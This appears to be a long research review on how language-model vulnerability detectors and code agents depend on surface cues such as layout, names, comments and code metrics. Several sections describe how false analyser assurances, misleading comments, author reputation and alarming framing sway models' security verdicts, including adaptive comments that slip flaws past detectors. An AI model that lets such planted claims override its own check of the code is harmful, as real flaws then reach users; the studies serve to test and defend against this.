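Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B could already write out its reasoning, and it flagged 28.2% of vulnerable functions and 24.8% of patched ones. Fine-tuning with reasoning raised these figures to 49.3% and 43.0%, so the model flagged many more functions but became only slightly better at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones.

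Another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, compared the faulty written explanations with GPT-5.4's and sorted the errors into eight types. False alarms often came from misreading the order in which code runs or from errors about what library functions do. In one setting, these two types accounted for 32.0% and 17.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder's false alarms, but only 6.1% and 5.2% of its missed flaws. Missed flaws more often involved errors about what counts as a given weakness, or about code that runs several tasks at once. These figures rest on one model's classification, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

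Huang and colleagues also argue that larger models alone are unlikely to fix the problem. Their experiments can't test this because all five models are about the same size. Code agents built on much larger, newer models now search whole codebases for flaws, but this is a different task because the agents have different information and tools.

### Harmless edits, in 2023 and 2026

TrapEval also changes code in seven ways that don't affect its behaviour: giving parameters random names, renaming functions, and adding code that can never run, comments, spaces, an unused function and line breaks. Together, these changes lowered the F1 scores of models without reasoning by 3.9 to 7.2 points. Models with reasoning lost at most about 1.1 points, and some improved slightly.

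These losses are small compared with those of earlier detectors. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on Big-Vul, a large collection of C and C++ functions. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe functions that a detector correctly passes, so guessing gives 50%. CodeT5+, a model with about 220 million parameters, scored 94.6% on the original code. After an automatic formatter changed only the layout, it scored about 59% in each of four common house styles. LineVul, another detector of that generation, fell from 93.1% to between 57.7% and 59.0%.

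The researchers attribute this to shortcuts in the data. Projects have house styles, and some contribute more vulnerable samples than others, so layout helps to predict the label. Wording can also help to predict it. LineVul correctly flagged a flawed PHP function but pointed to a harmless line that set up a table of numbers. In the training data, the line's symbols (`float`, `{{` and `}}`) had appeared together in 198 vulnerable functions and only 67 safe ones.

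To estimate performance without these cues, Imgrund and colleagues tested each model on several altered versions of the code and averaged the results, giving more weight to versions that a language model rated as more likely to occur. CodeT5+ scored 59.1%. Replacing variable names with random letters and removing comments lowered this to 50.7%, though they acknowledge that these changes also remove some genuine evidence.

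Training LineVul on uniformly formatted code raised its score on reformatted code to about 68%, but lowered its score on the original test from 93.1% to 83.6%. On a separate dataset from Chromium and Debian, the ordinary LineVul scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the version trained on uniform code scored 64%. The formatting test was therefore a better guide than the original test to how LineVul would do on new projects.

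The models in TrapEval are over thirty times larger than CodeT5+ and seem much less sensitive to layout, although the two studies use different data and measures. But these models still fail on patch pairs. A detector can be perfectly stable under harmless edits and still be useless. For example, a tool that flags every function would be stable but couldn't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

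### Can 23 simple counts do as well?

If detectors mostly learn what flawed code tends to look like, a much simpler tool might match them. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested this with 23 metrics computed from a function's syntax tree, including the number of local variables, the depth of nested loops, the number of `goto` statements, the number of pointer operations and the size of the tree. The researchers trained a combination of traditional classifiers on these metrics in ten minutes.

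They compared it with language models on PrimeVul, which merges and cleans several older collections. It contains 224,533 functions, of which 6,062, or 2.7%, are vulnerable:

| Detector | F1 (%) |
|---|---:|
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 20.7 |
| 23 counts | 20.3 |
| PDBERT, fine-tuned | 19.5 |
| CodeGen 2.5, fine-tuned | 18.6 |
| LineVul, fine-tuned | 18.5 |
| StarCoder 2, fine-tuned | 17.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted only | 5.8 |
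| GPT-4o, prompted only | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | 4.4 |

The difference in score between the 23 counts and UniXcoder, the best language model tested, is well within the margin of error. The number of local variables alone achieved more than 90% of the score of all 23 counts. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no special training for the task, scored about the same as flagging everything would, roughly 5%.

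The counts don't record variable names or which values the program compares. The two versions of the array function have identical counts, so this classifier must give them the same label. A detector can therefore match the best language model in the study without being able to recognise that fix.

Equal scores don't prove that the language models use the same information as the counts, so Weissberg and colleagues ran further checks. They could reconstruct most of the counts from the models' internal representations. Giving the counts to a model's final classifier along with its usual input changed the F1 score by less than 0.14 points on average, which suggests that the counts added little information the model didn't already have. The models' predictions also correlated with the counts.

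The last check was causal. For each function, the researchers retrieved the versions just before and after it in the project's history. They recorded how much the model's prediction and each count changed between versions. They then fitted a formula that predicts the change in the model's prediction from the changes in the counts, and calculated R², the share of the variation in the model's changes that the formula explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

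R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, each with about 125 million parameters, and close to 0 for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, each with about 7 billion. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models use other simple features, because if they analysed the code more deeply, they should have scored better. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

The test also isolates cause less well than the word "causal" suggests. A real edit that adds a loop also changes what the program does, so the model may be reacting to the new behaviour rather than the loop count. The researchers acknowledge that hidden factors like this could inflate the result. They also point out that many flaws can't be identified from a single function, which would limit every detector and make simple counts look better than they should.

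All the language models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models are any better. They are still a good reason to run the counts as a baseline in every new evaluation.

### Source text or syntax trees

Presenting the same program in a different form can also show what a detector relies on. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 3,100 artificial C and C++ examples and tested it on 2,740 Java programs, 1,325 of them safe. They gave the model either the source text or a syntax tree written out as text. The tree keeps the names but surrounds them with labels for each grammatical element.

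| Qwen3-8B | Input | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | Text | 83.0 | 76.3 | 65.3 |
| No fine-tuning | Tree | 100.0 | 99.9 | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned on text | Text | 94.8 | 86.6 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuned on text | Tree | 72.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuned on trees | Tree | 98.7 | 99.5 | 67.7 |

Switching the text-trained model to trees cut its false-positive rate by 28 points. Recall fell by less, so its lead over the false-positive rate grew from about 8 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues infer that the model had memorised C and C++ function names and idioms as signs of a vulnerability, and that the tree format disrupted these associations.

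The benefit depended on the combination. Without fine-tuning, the model flagged nearly all code presented as trees. It did the same after fine-tuning on trees, presumably because it learned surface patterns of the tree format. More training on text didn't help either. After two passes through about 70,700 examples, the model flagged every Java program in the test, which gave it an F1 score of 68.1%, almost the same as before.

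The effect also varied by type of flaw. For weak random numbers, where much depends on which of two similarly named Java tools the code uses, the false-positive rate fell from 77.1% to 24.4%. For weak encryption, it rose from 60.3% to 70.7%. The tree format had apparently removed some wording that helped the model recognise safe code.

Chen and colleagues suggest a consistency check in which a tool reports a flaw only if the model flags the program both as text and as a tree. On the Java test, this would remove 427 of 1,147 false alarms. It would also remove at least 319 correct reports, and recall would be at most 72.3% because the check drops any flaw the model misses in tree form. The remaining 720 false alarms would still affect 54% of the safe programs. The check may be useful for sending doubtful reports to a person, but it wouldn't make this model a reliable detector.

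The effect was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, whose false-positive rate fell from 98.3% to 90.5%. Qwen3-8B's results on Python programs resembled those on Java. It is unknown whether larger models behave the same way.

### When style is evidence of risk

There is a reasonable case for letting a detector use style. Long functions with many variables and complicated conditions are harder to get right, and a programmer who handles memory carelessly in one place may do so in another. *VulStyle* (Biringa, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a 125-million-parameter model that takes as input a function's text, parts of its syntax tree and a set of style features. Most of these features are kinds of syntax element, such as loops, declarations and pointer types, so "style" here means how programmers construct code more than how they name or space it.

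On Big-Vul, VulStyle reached an F1 score of 95.1%, compared with 89.1% for UniXcoder. VulStyle scored 47.1% without the syntax and style features, 58.6% with only the syntax features, and 61.0% with only the style features.

VulStyle's gains on the other datasets are smaller, and on DiverseVul it scored 31.2%, slightly below UniXcoder's 31.8%. On VulDeePecker, the paper reports an F1 score of 97.8%, but its own counts of right and wrong verdicts give 93.6%, only 0.2 points above UniXcoder. On Devign, VulStyle's 62.3% beats UniXcoder's 58.2%, but flagging every function as vulnerable would score 63.0%. VulStyle is still far better than that baseline because it flags 62% of vulnerable functions and only 32% of safe ones, a difference the F1 score doesn't reflect.

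The strongest result also comes from the dataset on which CodeT5+ scored 94.6% but lost most of its advantage when the code was run through a formatter. Biringa and colleagues argue that VulStyle should be harder to mislead because an attacker would have to change text, structure and style together. They give no measurements of this and did not test patch pairs.

VulStyle's failure analysis shows that the model sometimes flags safe code that uses risky-looking constructions. It can also miss misused encryption, numbers that overflow their storage and timing errors between tasks, because such code often looks normal. Style is less informative when a tool generated or formatted the code, which is a growing problem as language models write more code.

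Statistical evidence from one project may not carry over to another, either. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) trained a simple classifier on functions from FFmpeg, a video tool, using five counts and the words in each function. The classifier then ranked functions from QEMU, which simulates computers. Its average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts vulnerable functions first, was 0.436. A random ranking would score about 0.426, the share of QEMU functions labelled vulnerable.

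A security team can reasonably use this kind of evidence to choose which functions to read first, within a project where its value has been checked. But it can't show that a particular function contains a flaw, and it is especially weak evidence that a repair has worked. A repair that changes `<=` to `<` leaves the code's author, length and style as they were, so a detector that relies on them will give the repaired function the same warning as before.

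## How far do comments, reputation and tool reports sway a security verdict?

Code usually reaches a reviewer with comments, an author's name and a request worded in a particular way, and often with the output of other tools. None of this changes what the program does, and much of it, unlike a misleading variable name, isn't in the program. In several studies from 2026, such material changed models' verdicts on identical code, although one study of misleading comments found no clear effect.

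### Comments that contain the answer

In *Robustez de LLMs na Detecção de Vulnerabilidades em Contratos Inteligentes*, Alves and Henriques (2026) measured the effects of comments and names separately. They tested four open models on 143 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The contracts contain 207 labelled flaws, and a model got credit only if it named both the right type of flaw and the exact line.

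| F1 (%) | Original | Renamed | No comments | No comments, numbered lines | No comments, renamed, numbered lines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 68.4 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 23.2 | 0.6 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.9 | 48.1 | 5.6 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.2 | 44.1 | 1.0 | 33.8 | 27.4 |

Replacing the names with placeholders cut the F1 score by 7% to 30% of its original value, while removing the comments cut it by 89% to 99.5%.

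But the contracts come from a public collection whose maintainers, SmartBugs, labelled the flaws in comments. A comment at the top of each file lists the flawed lines, and another beside each flaw names its type. The smallest model's winning score of 75.7% therefore probably reflects an ability to copy labels. Alves and Henriques removed these labels along with the ordinary comments, so their experiment can't show how much ordinary comments matter.

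The models also had trouble counting lines and often pointed to blank ones. Numbering the lines recovered about half of the loss. The numbered versions without comments give the fairest test of renaming, because the models could no longer copy the labels. In those versions, renaming lowered F1 by only 1.6 to 6.4 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most, although it dates from 2026 and the two Llama models date from 2024.

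Comments also revealed some answers in an experiment by Rahman, Sakib and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*. They planted four flaws in a program that moves assets between blockchains. Five open models correctly diagnosed 24% of the vulnerable inputs without comments and 60% with the original comments, some of which described the flaw. Without comments, the models also frequently flagged the secure version, so counting alarms alone would have made them look much better.

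### False assurances from an analysis tool

Many security pipelines run a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, and pass its findings to a language model. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when those findings are wrong. Their study covers 916 patch pairs from PrimeVul, 16,572 audits, and eleven configurations of models from four Chinese companies, where a configuration is a model with its reasoning mode on or off.

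Liu and Gao built an analyser that lists risky operations in a function, such as array accesses, along with the checks that protect each one and any protection that is missing. They then audited the functions under six conditions:

- No notes.
- All the analyser's notes, all true.
- Only true notes about operations near the fix.
- Only true notes about other operations.
- False assurances, which describe a missing check in a vulnerable function as present.
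- False warnings, which describe an existing check in a patched function as missing or inadequate.

In the array example, a true note on the flawed loop would be that nothing keeps the counter below 10, and a false assurance would be that an earlier line does. For the repaired loop, a true note would be that the condition keeps the counter below 10, and a false warning would be that it doesn't.

A note can change a model's verdict just by drawing attention to a particular line, so comparing a false note with no note would mix this effect with the effect of the falsehood. Liu and Gao therefore compare true and false notes about the same operations in the same function. Both kinds direct the model to the same place, so any systematic difference in its verdicts comes from the notes' content.

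These are the results for the first four configurations:

| Correct verdicts (%) | Vulnerable code, true notes | Vulnerable code, false assurances | Patched code, true notes | Patched code, false warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| deepseek-chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

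The deepseek-v4-pro figures come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind, and its 14-point drop is not statistically significant, though the 11-point drop for deepseek-chat is. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, four of which found significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each lost 19 points, Qwen3.7-flash lost 14 and Qwen3.7-max lost 13. False warnings didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about 2 points in the two configurations tested, which is within the margin of error.

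The drops are measured against true notes, so they don't isolate the harm done by a false assurance. True notes on a vulnerable function include a correct warning, and replacing them removes that hint as well as adding a falsehood. Relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points over no notes, though this gain was not significant, so losing the hint may explain part of its 11-point drop.

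Accuracy can also hide a model's deference to the notes. A model that flags nearly everything, as qwen-plus does, has little room to move further towards "vulnerable". Liu and Gao therefore measure how far false notes move verdicts towards what the notes claim:

asymmetry = (change in "safe" verdicts under false assurances) − (change in "vulnerable" verdicts under false warnings)

For the seven later models, false assurances about vulnerable functions moved verdicts an average of 11 points towards "safe", compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings about patched functions moved verdicts an average of 6 points away from "vulnerable" on the same comparison. The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second, with each counted as positive if it follows the note, so it would be zero if models followed both kinds of false note equally. It averaged 16 points after rounding,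 with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. Liu and Gao had written down their prediction of this asymmetry before running those models.

The likely explanation is that a warning prompts a model to look for the missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason not to look. deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers under false warnings but only 28% under false assurances, by a word-matching count that misses some cases. Yet when asked in a separate prompt to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances.

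It also rejected 45% of the true warnings. So its better results under false warnings may partly reflect a general tendency to reject warnings, which would make it miss real flaws in other code.

### Telling a model to check, and checking separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The most promising change to the audit prompt was to label each assurance as a claim to verify. On the functions used to choose this wording, it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the contradicting source line beside a note didn't help. Deleting all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true.

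A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checks each claim against the code. A second call then audits the function, given the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicts. Liu and Gao fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested this once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, as it caught 23 flaws it had previously missed and missed 6 it had previously caught. Its accuracy with true notes didn't change. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant. The step therefore has solid support for one model, and it doubles the number of calls.

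The effect of false assurances also varied between samples. On the 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat scored only 6 points lower with false assurances than with true notes, which could be chance, but qwen-plus scored 11 points lower, although it had seemed unaffected before. Most configurations ran without reasoning, and all judged short functions in isolation, so the results may not carry over to agents that can read the surrounding code and run it.

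### Readier to flag code, or better at finding flaws?

A model can check a claim about a particular line against the code, but not a claim about the author's reputation. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied three kinds of context, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. In the first, the prompt stressed either a smooth development process or the consequences of missing a flaw. In the second, it attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. In the third, it included a report that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.

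The study covers eight models and three programming languages. For C and C++, it uses 435 patch pairs from PrimeVul. The table gives the change in the share of functions flagged, in percentage points, when the alarming version replaced the reassuring one. The first number in each cell is for vulnerable functions and the second for patched ones:

| Model | Framing | Author | Earlier verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
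| GPT-5.2 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −4.4 / −5.8 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.9 / +20.6 | +3.8 / +3.4 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | +35.0 / +36.8 | +17.6 / +18.4 | +40.9 / +44.6 |

The two numbers in each cell are nearly equal. With the reassuring framing, GPT-5.2 flagged 69.1% of vulnerable functions and 67.1% of patched ones. With the alarming framing, it flagged 90.5% and 88.7%. The model flagged more code under the alarming framing but was no better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from patched ones, as the gap between recall and the false-positive rate hardly changed, from 2.0 to 1.8 points. Across all 48 comparisons of this kind, each extra point of recall came with about one extra point in the false-positive rate.

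Context can also make a model worse at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones. The table shows little difference between the two authors for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because both shifted its verdicts similarly. With a neutral prompt, it flagged 73.1% of vulnerable functions and 63.5% of patched ones. When the prompt named the security engineer as the author, these shares rose to 83.2% and 79.5%, and the gap shrank from 9.7 to 3.7 points.

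A junior developer's code may well deserve a closer look, so some of this context might be legitimate evidence. If so, the extra scrutiny should have turned up real flaws more often than imaginary ones, but it didn't. GPT-5.2, unusually, flagged more code when it was attributed to the security engineer. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that it flagged only under that attribution. Its explanations identified the actual flaw in two, identified part of it in two more, and were wrong for the other five.

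The experiment has two limitations. The models could barely separate the pairs even with a neutral prompt, so they had little ability that context could improve or damage. The prompt also barred them from writing out their reasoning and limited explanations to ten words, which may have made them easier to sway. In a simulated review pipeline, Shahriar and colleagues also found that false context could suppress many correct detections and that instructions to ignore it did not reliably prevent this.

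Liu and Gao argue that this picture needs qualifying, because models follow false assurances more than false warnings, and a simple change in readiness would make them follow both equally. The two findings are compatible, because a warning about a missing check gives a model something specific to verify, which a bare verdict of "safe" does not.

### Why did misleading comments have so little effect in one study?

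Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, reached a more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one flaw, and added comments falsely claiming, for example, that someone had already reviewed the code. None of the eight models tested did significantly worse than on the same programs without comments. Four of them also appear, at least by name or family, in the studies that found large effects:

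| Model | Detected without comments (%) | Detected with misleading comments (%) | Flaws newly missed | Flaws newly found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.9 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0 | 93.0 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 71.0 | 12 | 11 |

Given this overlap, the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B barely changed here, but its recall changed by 41 points depending on the reported verdict of an earlier scan.

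Sample size explains some of the difference. Thornton's counts are compatible with a true loss of up to about 10 points for Llama 3.3, and about 6 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Thornton's test could therefore miss an effect in the weaker models like the 8-point average loss that Liu and Gao found for deepseek-chat across their three test sets, but it would not miss a shift of 20 or 40 points. Even if a model had missed five flaws it previously caught and caught none it previously missed, the change would have fallen short of the usual threshold for significance.

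The flaws were also easier. Conventional analysis tools could detect every one, and the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of them in bare code. Comments probably have less influence when a flaw is easy to recognise. Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern. The author's reputation shifted recall by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require careful reasoning, but by 8.6 for those with recognisable patterns. Difficulty can't fully explain the result, because the three open models Thornton tested, all from 2024, missed 28% to 47% of the flaws in bare code and still showed no clear net loss.

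The studies also differ in where the claim appeared. Thornton put it in the code under review, where a model has reason to treat it as the programmer's opinion. In the other two studies it came with the instructions, and Liu and Gao's prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code. Models may defer more to a claim that the person asking seems to endorse. None of these studies tested this directly by putting the same claim in both places. Liu and Gao also cite *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), in which false safety claims in comments did get past detectors. That attack adapted its comments, while Thornton's were fixed in advance.

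Thornton's scoring may also hide some of the effect. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so a model could repeat "SQL injection" from a comment, call the code safe, and still be counted as detecting the flaw. An audit found one such case among 14 answers to the more elaborate comments. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the keywords were the same with and without comments, but this kind of error can occur only when there is a comment to repeat. The study also included no safe code, so it can't show whether comments made the models more likely to flag any code, safe or not.

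The same gap affects Thornton's advice on remedies. Giving four of the commercial models a conventional analysis tool's findings raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 27 of 57 missed flaws, but every program contained a flaw and the study didn't test false findings. Removing comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection from 93% to 89%. Thornton treats this as a reason to keep them, but the same four-point difference was too small to be significant in the main comparison.

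## Do the strongest agents still depend on how code is written?

Code agents now find serious flaws in browsers and operating systems, and they write proofs that some programs are free of certain errors. A model that recognised flawed code only by its appearance could hardly do either. Yet in a controlled test from 2026, leading agents found known flaws much less often after routine-looking edits that left those flaws in place. These findings are compatible because an agent may understand the code it reads but still have trouble navigating a large codebase after someone reorganises it.

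### Flaws found in real software

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built on flaws in widely used software. One runs an attacker's commands through the Chrome browser after a single click. Another runs them on a Linux machine without any action by its user, and a third bypasses the Android lock screen. Such attacks have several steps, and each has to work on the real program, so a plausible account of the code is not enough to build one.

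The model has had many other successes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by late November, and that 629 of these vulnerabilities had confirmed patches. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, outside firms review some of the findings, and the true-positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm, including duplicates and flaws that a project decides not to fix. A patch is good evidence that a report was right, but maintainers now receive far more reports than they used to, so a missing patch is weak evidence that a report was wrong.

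None of these figures measures recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed in the same projects. They also can't show whether an agent would have found the same flaw if the code had been written differently.

### Why a crash is better evidence than a verdict

A proof-of-concept input, which triggers the flaw, is much harder to produce by luck than a correct verdict of "vulnerable". Suppose the faulty array loop is part of a program that reads score files, and that the loop runs only if a file has a valid header and contains a reset command. To trigger the flaw, an agent has to work out both conditions from the code and write a file that meets them. A memory checker can then show whether the file causes the stray write.

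A crash confirms the agent's conclusion but doesn't show how the agent reached it. The agent may have analysed the code only after a comment or function name led it to the right place. An agent's failure to produce a crash is also poor evidence that the code is safe.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and notes that automated tools rarely detect such bugs. For example, if a function named `is_admin` returns true for every user, the program still runs without an error. The name may be the best evidence of what the programmer intended, so an agent that ignored names would be worse at finding this flaw.

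Anthropic's researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and got the best results from the simplest methods. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists discoveries in macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip-security project Caliptra and eBPF, a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the operating system's core. Agents can therefore find some flaws without a crash to guide them, but someone then has to confirm that the behaviour is wrong, because a memory checker can't.

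### Proofs about compiled code

Besides using a crash to show that a flaw exists, researchers can use a proof to show that code lacks a certain kind of flaw. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

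The work built on existing fuzz tests, in which a small program feeds a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking system, verified them.

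Such a checker rejects a false proof however reassuring the names in the code are. The three versions of the array function compile to the same instructions, so a proof about one would hold for the others, and none of them has a valid proof that it stays inside the array. Names may well help a model find a proof when a valid one exists.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from the Russian technology news site OpenNET. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them could make libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write past the end of a memory buffer. A general sense of which code looks risky would not easily explain these results.

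Still, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only the system model and specification it was given. Here the model is a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, running on a RISC-V processor. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover problems caused by multiple threads, separately loaded libraries or misbehaving hardware.

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors instead, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 have since published a proof that covers a complete run of an x86 program, though it assumes one specific processor, among other things.

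Flaws can also lie in code that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory flaw in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

### The same flaw in reorganised code

Testing whether agents depend on how code is written requires versions of a program that contain the same flaw but are written differently. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago ran such a test in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, using tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software.

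They took flaws that an agent had found in real projects and ran the agent again on the versions just before and after, having confirmed that a known input still triggered the flaw. The agent often succeeded on one version and failed on the next. In the networking library Mongoose, for example, it found the flaw in one version but not in an adjacent version, where two related function calls were in separate files. There it followed false leads until its budget ran out.

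For a more controlled test, the researchers collected 2,047 real changes to C and C++ code and used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to extract recurring kinds of edit. They kept the 21 most frequent, which reorganise code, add safeguards or improve speed. For comparison, they used six standard edits from earlier robustness studies, such as renaming, removing comments and changing the layout.

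DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also applied the edits, without being told where the flaw was. The researchers rebuilt each edited program and ran its tests. They also fuzzed the original for 48 hours, replayed the resulting inputs on the edited version and compared the outputs. Finally, they checked that a known input still triggered the flaw.

The agents received the whole codebase and were told that it contained a flaw, but not what or where it was. They had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the patched one. Each task was therefore a patch-pair test decided by running the code, and a tool that flagged everything would score zero. Each agent had three attempts at each version, with a limit of $2 or 100 steps per attempt.

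The study covers seven models and three harnesses, in nine combinations. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its steps. The last column shows how much of its original success rate each combination lost, on average, across the 21 kinds of edit:

| Model and harness | Success on original code (%) | Share of that success lost (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3 | 41.8 |
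| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3 | 39.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | about 48 | 55.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7 | 33.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7 | 30.1 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0 | 38.0 |

Mean success fell from 32.8% on the original code to 26.9% after the standard edits and 19.1% after the edits modelled on ordinary development. For the best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, the same three figures were 63.3%, 45.0% and 36.8%.

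Stronger agents weren't less sensitive to the edits. Claude Mythos 5.2's success rate fell by the largest proportion, although *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it better at discovering vulnerabilities. The choice of harness mattered more than the edits. GPT-6 Sol solved 53.3% of the original tasks with Codex but 20.0% with DeepSeek Harness, a difference of 33 points. The edits lowered its success rate with Codex by about 21 points.

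Zhu and colleagues propose such edits as a way to slow attackers while developers look for flaws. But the edits leave the flaws in place, and they would hinder a friendly researcher's agent as much as an attacker's.

### More money and more thinking

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol larger budgets on six kinds of edit that had substantially lowered its success. At the standard $2, it did about 33 to 35 points worse on the edited code than on the original. Raising the budget to $8 narrowed the gap to 19.8 points, but the improvement had stopped by $4. With reasoning set to maximum at $2, the gap was 25.1 points.

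The researchers also examined 109 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol on six tasks that it had solved in their original form. The agent ran out of budget in only 20% of them. In the other 80%, it stopped early and submitted an input that didn't trigger the flaw, so a larger budget would have been little help. Failed attempts also produced less text than successful ones, with an average of 7,091 output tokens (short pieces of text) against 8,685.

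The test's rules partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol didn't notice. The prompt told agents to reason only from the source code and forbade them to build or run the project. CyberGym's prompt tells the agent to submit its input and continue until the program crashes. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned at once that its input had failed and could have tried again. It might still not have found the flaw, but the 80% figure was measured without the feedback that security agents normally have.

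The experiment is therefore a good test of how well agents understand code by reading it, but it probably overstates how much the same edits would hinder an agent that can run the program.

### About ten tasks

The small number of tasks is a larger weakness. Zhu and colleagues chose 186 representative tasks from CyberGym, then used a subset whose size they don't report. Most of the success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which is what ten tasks with three attempts each would produce. Their statistics on the edits also fit ten tasks. They list 17 or 18 codebases for each kind of edit, and eight of those would come from a follow-up experiment, leaving nine or ten.

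With ten tasks, small differences mean little. Some edits raised the success rates of three combinations, and the biggest gain in percentage terms was GLM-5.3's rise from 10.0% to 16.7%. That would be five successes in 30 attempts instead of three.

The main result looks firmer, with an average drop of 13.7 points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 19.3, *p* = 0.004). But the sample for these statistics is the nine combinations, not the tasks. The statistics therefore support the claim that agents in general do worse on these particular edited programs, but don't measure how much the drop would vary with a different set of programs.

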